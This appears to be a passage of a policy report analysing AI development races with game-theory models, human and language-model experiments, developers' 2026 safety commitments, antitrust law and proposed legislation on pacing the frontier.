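The case against sanctioning every risk-taker is weaker than it appears from these figures. At a risk of 25 per cent, two unsafe teams expect 3,850 units each per race, while two safe teams expect 5,100 each. Unsafe teams have a higher expected payoff per round only because they finish in two thirds of the time, and the model counts the rounds they save as being worth as much as any others. That assumption is reasonable for companies that move from one product to the next, but not for a race for a prize that can be won only once.

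The model also leaves out harm to people outside the race. Han and colleagues report that their main results for short races still hold if a disaster hurts the other teams. But at a risk of 25 per cent, the advantage of unsafe development disappears if each disaster does about 1,800 units of harm to outsiders, less than a fifth of the prize. Over-regulation is a reasonable worry when a product's failures mainly hurt its maker, but it is a poor argument against penalties when a failure could injure many other people.

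### Pledges that expose only those who make them

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a way to sanction unsafe teams without knowing the risk. Before a race, two teams may pledge to develop safely. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a team that breaks it can be punished. A team that openly refuses to pledge may take any risk it likes. The model has five strategies:

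| Strategy | Pledges | If both teams pledged | If there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Safe, and slows a partner that breaks the pledge | Unsafe |
| Non-punishing pledger | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| False pledger | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe |
| Unpledged safe team | No | – | Safe |

With peer punishment, the partner slows a pledge-breaker by β and itself by α, as before. With institutional punishment, an outside body slows the pledge-breaker instead, so no team loses speed by punishing, and the model no longer includes the punishing pledger.

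Teams that openly take risks prevail when the risk is low, teams that pledge and punish prevail when it is moderate, and teams that act safely without pledging prevail when it is high. Each outcome earns the teams the most at that level of risk. Results are similar when an institution does the punishing.

This works because a punishing pledger that meets an open risk-taker has no pledge to keep, so it also develops unsafely and both earn 77(1 − d). Two pledgers who meet earn 51, minus the cost of the pledge. Neither strategy can exploit the other, so the one that earns more against its own kind spreads. Pledging spreads when the risk is above about 34 per cent, almost exactly the level at which safety becomes better for both teams. A lone pledger also loses little until another pledger appears, unlike a lone safe team.

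Sanctions are still necessary because of false pledgers, which earn 152.4(1 − d) from a partner that stays safe and never punishes. A false pledger loses the race to a partner that punishes when α = 0.3 and β = 1, but still wins, though slowly, when α = β = 1. Han and colleagues find that some false pledgers persist in the second case. A pledger that does not punish is a second-order free-rider because it relies on others to make false pledges unprofitable. The institutional version removes that role but does not specify who would pay for the institution.

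The mechanism also relies on a second threat, which the paper discusses less, that pledgers will cut corners whenever their rival refuses to pledge. If they stayed safe instead, they would earn 0.6 against an open risk-taker while the risk-taker would earn 152.4(1 − d), and the original dilemma would return. Teams therefore pledge partly because the alternative is a race in which both teams are unsafe. A developer that considers unsafe development unacceptable could not make that threat sincerely.

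The mechanism also does not remove the need to know the risk. The teams, rather than the regulator, must learn it, which they do by copying whatever has worked well on average. They can learn this way from frequent, survivable failures, but not from a disaster that happens once.

In both models with sanctions, each race has exactly two teams. The models can show whether one team has a reason to punish another, but not whether several would join forces, how many would be enough, or what a bystander gains. Han and colleagues expect pledges among more than two teams to give the same qualitative results and leave them for later research. That may not hold, because if two of three teams pledge and stay safe, the third can be unsafe and win the prize.

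A pledge that takes effect only if every team signs would avoid this. A team that refused would face only unsafe rivals, and it would benefit from refusing only if the risk were below 33 per cent, regardless of the number of teams. But a single team that misjudged the risk or disliked the agreement could end safe development for all. The players in Amsterdam who rejected partial institutions accepted the same kind of trade-off in groups of four.

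### Four punishers and a bystander

This example, which is not from any of these papers, extends the sanction on speed to a 100-step race between six teams, one of them unsafe. Safe teams move 1 step per round and the unsafe team moves 1.5. Each punisher reduces the target's speed by 0.2 and its own by 0.1, starting in the second round.

| Punishers | Target's speed | Punishers' speed | Rounds the target needs | Who wins |
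|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | – | 67 | The target |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 77 | The target |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 91 | The target |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 110 | The two bystanders |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 142 | The bystander |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 198 | The five punishers |

Three punishers slow the target to their own speed, but it keeps the half-step lead it gained in the first round. Four punishers slow it enough that it falls behind them. The fifth safe team, which punishes nobody, still moves at speed 1. It finishes after 100 rounds, while the punishers need 111, so it wins all 10,000 units.

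In the five-player public goods game, a second-order free-rider ended 1 unit ahead of each punisher, but in the race it wins the whole prize. The four punishers would also have won no prize if they had let the unsafe team go ahead, so they have almost nothing to gain by stopping it. Even one round of punishment is enough to lose them the prize, because if the target then reforms and all safe teams return to a speed of 1, each punisher remains a tenth of a step behind the second-order free-rider until the end.

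Sharing the cost of punishment helps less than in the earlier games. If the punishers together lose 0.1 in speed, however many take part, three are enough to finish ahead of the target, because each still moves at about 0.97. Four would move at 0.975 and finish after about 103 rounds, still behind the bystander. Even with the increasing returns that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles assume, the four would finish just behind it. When the winner takes everything, punishers can avoid losing to a bystander only if their cost is zero or every safe team bears the same cost.

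The safe teams could arrange the second of these. If all five divide the four punishers' total loss of 0.4 equally, each moves at a speed of 0.92, the target falls behind, and each safe team wins 2,000. They could get the same result by agreeing in advance to share the prize. They could also agree that each will punish only if the other four do (a threshold of τ = 4). A team that joins then wins 2,000, and a team that refuses leaves the prize to the unsafe team. With a threshold of 3, the coalition could punish without one of its members, and each team would want to be that member.

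How much a punisher loses by slowing down depends on the prize. If developers mainly compete for market earnings, which they share in proportion to their speed, a punisher that slows down by a tenth loses roughly a tenth of its revenue. The problem then resembles ordinary second-order free-riding, and cost sharing helps as before.

A coalition of all five safe teams has the opposite problem, because it gains from punishing. If the threat deters the sixth team from unsafe development, all six finish together and each wins 1,667. If the coalition carries out the threat, its members win 2,000 each, a little later. As with Nordhaus's tariff, members need no further reason to impose the penalty. But the same five teams would gain just as much by slowing a rival that had always been safe. Han and colleagues mention that competitors may have nefarious reasons to slow one another, for example through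 a cyber-attack, but assume that only safe teams punish and that they punish only unsafe teams. In a race for a single prize, antisocial punishment benefits the punishers, so someone outside the coalition needs to establish who broke the rules.

### How people race

Two studies from 2026 tested behaviour in this kind of race. Neither allowed players to punish anyone, alone or jointly, but they show how players respond to risk and to one another, which affects what a sanction could achieve.

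Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. A safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more in the round itself. If one player chose unsafe and the other safe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. If both made the same choice, each earned 2 units for unsafe and 1 for safe.

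The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
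|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. People took modestly more risks in the 10 per cent treatment, which the researchers added later. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured before the race with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played.

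When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything. In an evolutionary model of the same game, Fernández Domingos and Han find that the successful strategy opens with an unsafe choice when the maximum is 60 per cent and with a safe choice when it is 90 per cent. If players strongly favour strategies with higher payoffs, unsafe choices fall from 98 per cent to about 2 per cent between these two levels. People showed no comparable change, and the model matched their behaviour better when the researchers assumed that players copied success only weakly and often chose at random.

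The form of the penalty may explain part of the result. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. That choice adds a risk of about 7 per cent when the maximum penalty is 60, and 10 per cent when it is 90. The player's expected payoff is then 103 or 99 units respectively, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize. Raising the maximum penalty therefore hardly discourages the first unsafe choice. A sanction that removes the lead gained in each unsafe round would work differently, because no single unsafe choice would be profitable.

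The odds that a player chose unsafe development were also about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. If one player's unsafe choice provokes another's, preventing the first could protect a whole race, but retaliating by cutting corners, as the pledgers do in Han and colleagues' model, could spread the unsafe behaviour it is meant to prevent. However, this finding comes from an exploratory analysis. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the association was less than half as strong as in the comparable main analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance.

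The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player one step further ahead had about a quarter lower odds of choosing unsafe development. This result was barely significant, and only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more unsafe choices. Players who are ahead often got there by being unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from habit. If falling behind does make people take risks, sanctions on speed could backfire, because they put the target behind its rivals and the punishers behind any bystander.

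### How language models race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player race to seven language models and compared them with the participants in the human experiment. Each model played 30 races.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
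| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The players behind these averages responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. It behaved much more like the evolutionary model than people did, and a sufficiently large penalty might deter it. GPT-5-nano rarely acted unsafely, so a penalty would have changed little. The rival's last move best predicted the next choice of humans and Claude Sonnet 5, while the level of risk best predicted that of two of the Gemini models. If a coalition set the same penalty for all of these players, it would deter some of them and not others.

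Instructions could affect the models' choices even more than the rules of the race. Pham and colleagues gave the models six different descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-tolerant raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. Penalizing an AI agent may therefore achieve less than penalizing whoever writes its instructions.

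It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. The test shows that a model can describe a penalty correctly and still fail to take it into account, but this model was not one of the seven, so the test does not show that they made the same mistakes.

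Larger races are closer to a coalition's situation, but Pham and colleagues used only the two small GPT models in the 180 they ran.

| Teams in the race | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of teams, although the theory for short races might suggest they would. The comparison is not a clean test because the payoffs also changed with the number of teams. Market earnings stayed at 4 units per round, split among all the teams, and precautions always cost each safe team 1 unit. Three safe teams therefore earned 0.33 units each per round, four earned nothing and five lost 0.2 each, so safety became less profitable as the group grew. A test of joint punishment would have to hold these payoffs steady, let several teams slow the same rival,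 and record whether any of them left the punishment to others in order to win the prize.

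## Could AI developers enforce safety commitments on one another?

In the race models, each team can see whether its rival skipped precautions, and some teams can respond by slowing the rival down. The leading AI developers made several safety commitments in 2026, but as of December, none of these requires one developer to act when another breaks a commitment.

### What the developers have promised

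Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that requires it to add safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In the race model, a safe team that faces an unsafe one earns almost nothing, which may explain why a developer would find such a pledge hard to keep alone.

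In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
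3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators' job is to check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reproduces the reply in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same access the same day. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed with Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they developed.

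On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its text. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to a committee of its board. The Accord is voluntary. It sets up no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

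Anthropic then went somewhat further by itself. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also plans to try waiting 14 days between finishing a model and using it in research on the next one.

| Commitment | Who could see a breach | Who has to respond |
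|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators, as far as their access reaches | Nobody outside the company |
| White House Accord | The company's internal team and its auditor | A committee of the company's own board |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic, and perhaps its evaluators | Nobody outside the company |

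The table does not include rivals. A competitor willing to punish a breach would first have to learn of it, and the Accord sends the auditors' findings to the board of the company under audit. Competitors could learn of breaches if the embedded evaluators published what they found. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither company has granted the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

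Some promises are also too vague for anyone to catch a breach. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but only Anthropic knows what it believes.

### Who could act together

The six signatories of the Accord are the obvious candidates for a coalition, but they are not equal competitors. Nvidia sells chips to developers that compete with one another, so it can harm a target without racing against it. Alberto, who blogs about AI, argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress.

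If he is right, the bystander problem in the six-team race is less severe than it looked. The bystander beat the four punishers by only 11 rounds, so it would have lost to them if it had started more than 11 steps behind. Two leaders far ahead of everyone else could punish each other without a bystander overtaking them, but the one that punished would still risk falling behind its target.

The members would also need to signal that they are willing to punish, and the signal would have to require a sacrifice large enough to deter liars. An endorsement on social media requires none. Anthropic's six-week delay is a better signal, because a company in a close race loses time to its rivals by starting late. But Anthropic used the delay to protect its model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). A company would want both for its own sake,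 and no rival can know when the training would otherwise have started.

In terms of the public goods game, the delay shows that Anthropic is willing to contribute, but neither Anthropic nor anyone else has given any sign that they would sacrifice more to penalise a developer that did not. A deposit that a developer would lose if it failed to act on an evaluator's finding would be a clearer signal, but no developer has offered one.

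### What members could withhold

Developers and their suppliers have several things that a rival wants, and withholding each of them would work differently.

| Penalty | Members needed | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sharing safety research and test results | Most of those who share | Everyone exposed to a less safe model |
| Refuse cloud capacity | All the large suppliers | The suppliers, in lost sales |
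| Refuse advanced chips | Perhaps one | The chipmaker, unless others buy the same chips |
| Stop buying the developer's products | Many large customers | The customers |
| Exclude its staff from joint research | Most research partners | Both sides, in lost knowledge |

The first penalty burdens members the least, but it is also the least sensible, because a developer that has been careless about safety becomes more dangerous if others stop telling it about flaws they have found.

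Withholding cloud capacity would hurt a developer far more, but only if every large supplier took part. Suppose a developer buys 12 units of computing a year, split equally among three suppliers. If all three refuse to sell, each loses 4 units of sales and the developer has to stop or shrink. If one keeps selling, it gains the 8 units the other two gave up, and the developer is barely affected. The coalition needs every supplier, as in a threshold group, but here a supplier profits if it keeps selling while the others refuse.

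Withholding chips as a punishment may not require a coalition. A dominant chipmaker could refuse to supply one developer and lose almost nothing, if other buyers would take the same chips at the same price. It could therefore impose a very large fine on its own. But it would have little to gain from punishing, since it sells to careful and careless developers alike.

A sanctioned developer could retaliate by withdrawing its products or research from the coalition's members, hiring away their staff, or taking them to court.

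### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat such agreements in two ways. Some, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, are illegal per se, which means the court does not ask whether they did any good. For others, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

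A joint promise to develop AI more slowly could count as an agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight warn that if a court put it in the first group, a safety justification would probably not save it. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, looks very different to a court. Existing law only partly protects cooperative research. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports his proposal as a request for such a waiver.

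An agreement to punish adds a second problem, because a joint refusal to deal may itself violate antitrust law. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They argued that they were only defending themselves against wrongful copying, but the Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the boycott. Courts have since become less quick to condemn every joint refusal, but a group that controls something its rivals need to compete still faces legal risk.

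By contrast, US law generally lets a single company choose its customers, with exceptions for monopolists. The law therefore gives more freedom to a company that punishes alone, and bears the whole cost, than to a coalition that could share it. It also hinders the signalling that coalitions rely on, because a court could read a message such as "we will refuse to supply this developer if you do" as evidence of an illegal agreement.

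### A punisher with legal powers

Government enforcement would avoid most of these difficulties. Amodei now proposes legislation with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks even for models they only train or use internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the evaluators inside each company would become a legal requirement. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Finally, the authorities could block the training or use of a model if progress in capability ran too far ahead of progress in safety.

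Such a law would work like a common punishment fund, and no developer would have to slow itself down to punish another. It would also cover developers that never signed a commitment. InfoCom reports Amodei's argument that one company backing out of a voluntary commitment is enough to endanger the public, which purely voluntary promises can't prevent.

He would also keep existing liability for harm, so that obeying the new rules would not shield a company from lawsuits. This penalty needs no coalition, because the victims bring the case. But it comes after the harm, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the company is worth. thezvi agrees that liability is not enough on its own, and doubts that audits will help much unless the law specifies who judges a risk report and what happens to a developer whose report is inadequate.

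Trump has rejected a slowdown, so the White House is unlikely to support such a law soon. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he called the Accord corporate "self-policing". He has set up a Super Intelligence Force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

Congress may be more willing. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The podcast host Rob Wiblin counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or eleven Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks overcoming a filibuster is probably achievable, but overriding a veto would be very hard at present.

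He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. These would help others find out about breaches, though they would not punish anyone by themselves. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some lawmakers want to go much further, with Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders backing a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

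### A leader that slows down by itself

Punishment may matter less than this suggests. Amodei relies partly on a "race to the top." He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take an interest in it. If he is right, job candidates reward safety without any agreement among developers. OpenAI's quick promise to match the embedded evaluators fits this account, though the promise was also easy to make. As Amodei concedes, the effect is strongest when the careful company is ahead, and staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

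Fear of disaster could also restrain a leader. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models this with two firms. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

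There is no danger while the more capable firm is no further ahead than safety. Once it is, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A_own, facing a rival with capability A_rival, earns profits at the rate

exp(αA_own − βA_rival),

where α is greater than β and both are positive. A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

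Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with safety. If both keep pace with safety, they run no risk and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ. For simplicity, let λ be the same at any distance ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh then find three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own strategy. Permanent pacing is not, because either firm would do better by racing.
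- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

The first boundary is the growth both firms give up by pacing together, and the second is the growth one firm gives up by slowing down alone.

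In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may advance a little further, but then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up, unless safety is already too far behind. It waits because a disaster would destroy its own profits too. In one example from the middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the leader expected its rival to stop once the two were level, it would slow down.

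The middle case matters most for developers who say they would like to slow down but cannot do so alone. In this case, each developer has to expect the other to stop, but neither has to punish the other. A public agreement might create that expectation even if nobody could enforce it.

Punishment matters again when firms hide their progress. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability stays secret, and earns nothing, until a fixed time has passed. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out and races too. The next table, calculated from the paper's formula, gives the longest delay at which pacing still holds, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and constant risk. It treats one unit of time as a year.

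| Hazard rate λ | Chance of disaster in a year ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.6 | 45% | 5 weeks |
| 0.7 | 50% | 10 weeks |
| 0.8 | 55% | 18 weeks |
| 0.9 | 59% | 32 weeks |
| 1.0 or more | 63% or more | Pacing holds at any delay |

These are illustrative values for very impatient firms whose profits can grow extremely fast, so the pattern matters more than the exact number of weeks. Embedded evaluators who reveal internal progress shorten the delay, which Fudenberg and Koh give as a reason for a firm to want them. The evaluators do not need to penalise anyone, because a firm that races is penalised when its rival races in response. This threat is credible because once one firm races, the other earns more by racing than by holding back, so no second-order free-rider problem arises. But the resulting race endangers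 everyone, including people who own neither firm.

The table also shows that firms' self-interest gives the public little protection. Both firms race even at a 33 per cent yearly chance of disaster, because in the model a disaster costs them only their future profits. If pacing cost firms 10 percentage points of profit growth a year, they would not slow down at a disaster risk of 5 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would pace at lower risks.

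Their model has only two firms. If a third firm raced regardless, slowing down would benefit the other two only in the range of highest risk. That firm would have to be persuaded or constrained in some other way.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Developers often justify racing by saying that somebody else would build the technology if they did not. They are treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by building regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. A simple calculation gives reason to doubt that the race has this structure.

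Suppose winning has value W and losing to a rival has value −W. Whoever builds first causes a catastrophe with probability p, and the catastrophe reduces everyone's payoff by H. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pH |
| Build | (1 − p)W − pH | −pH |

If a rival builds, a developer always does better to build too. If the rival pauses, pausing is better when p, the risk of catastrophe, is greater than W/(W + H), where W is the benefit of winning and H is the harm from a catastrophe. This threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which players want to cooperate if they expect others to do the same. Developers then don't need the threat of a penalty to keep an agreement,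 as long as they have good reason to believe that the others are keeping it.

A player should pause if the probability that the rival also pauses is greater than (1 − p)W/(pH). With H = 9W, the player would have to be certain that the rival will pause if the risk is 10 per cent, 63 per cent confident if it is 15 per cent, and 44 per cent confident if it is 20 per cent. The player needs much more confidence in each rival when there are several. At a risk of 20 per cent with five rivals who decide independently, the player would have to be about 84 per cent confident in each of them. So a group of six could easily end up racing even where the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

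The result also depends on who measures the harm. Someone who would die in a catastrophe may well consider it many times worse than winning is good. In purely financial terms, a company can lose at most what it owns and hopes to earn. If H is no larger than W, the risk has to exceed 50 per cent, which is similar to what Fudenberg and Koh find for firms that care only about profit.

The calculation also assumes that both players face the same risk, but each developer may believe it is more careful than the rest. If each puts the average developer's risk at 15 per cent and its own at 8 per cent, and H is nine times W, all of them will build even when the others pause. Penalties would change that, and so might an outside evaluator whose estimates the developers trusted more than their own.

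The calculation also leaves out any difference between leaders and followers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarises a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes one. In one of the model's four outcomes, both sides prefer to pause but fear that the other will exploit them, as in the stag hunt. In another, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the column, the follower in that case stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but restricting its chip supply does not have the same effect. That counts against chip sanctions on a follower such as China, though a column's summary of a preprint is weak evidence.

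Assurance is hard to provide in any of these games. The column compares a limit on how fast AI improves itself with arms control. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators embedded in the data centre can tell the difference, so they may do more for an agreement than any penalty the developers could impose on one another.

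### Penalties as a weapon against rivals

Leading companies could also use safety penalties to keep competitors out. In the race between six teams, five safe teams gained exactly as much by slowing a safe rival as by slowing an unsafe one, so a coalition of competitors has a motive to find fault even with safe rivals.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is an example of such a dispute. A gas industry association tested burners for safety, and gas utilities refused to supply gas for models it had not approved. One manufacturer, whose burner had failed twice, claimed that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a case under the Sherman Act if this was true, but did not decide whether it was. A group of AI developers that refused computing capacity to a rival because of the group's own safety tests would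 risk facing the same claim.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would burden new companies most, since only established ones can easily afford to comply. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A new company could not pay $200 million a year, though it would presumably have far less for an evaluator to examine. The article also questions the independence of METR, an evaluation organisation that claims to take no money from AI companies, because a co-founder of one of its funders now works at Anthropic.

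In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company currently winning it set the pace. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down at the same time keeps its lead.

Whether pacing favours the leader depends on how the rule works. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, only the firm at the front waits, and the one behind can catch up. A rule that applied only above a certain capability level would have a similar effect, and would not restrict small developers until they reached it. A speed limit for everyone would preserve the existing order. So would a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete with leading companies' products. Leading companies' support for a rule is more convincing when they would lose their lead under it.

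To guard against misuse, outside evaluators could determine who broke the rules and publish the facts, and a public authority could set the penalty, which the developer could appeal. Developers would then no longer choose whom to punish, and they would lose most of their control over when and how severely to punish. That control makes joint punishment attractive to its members, so some may prefer a voluntary accord.
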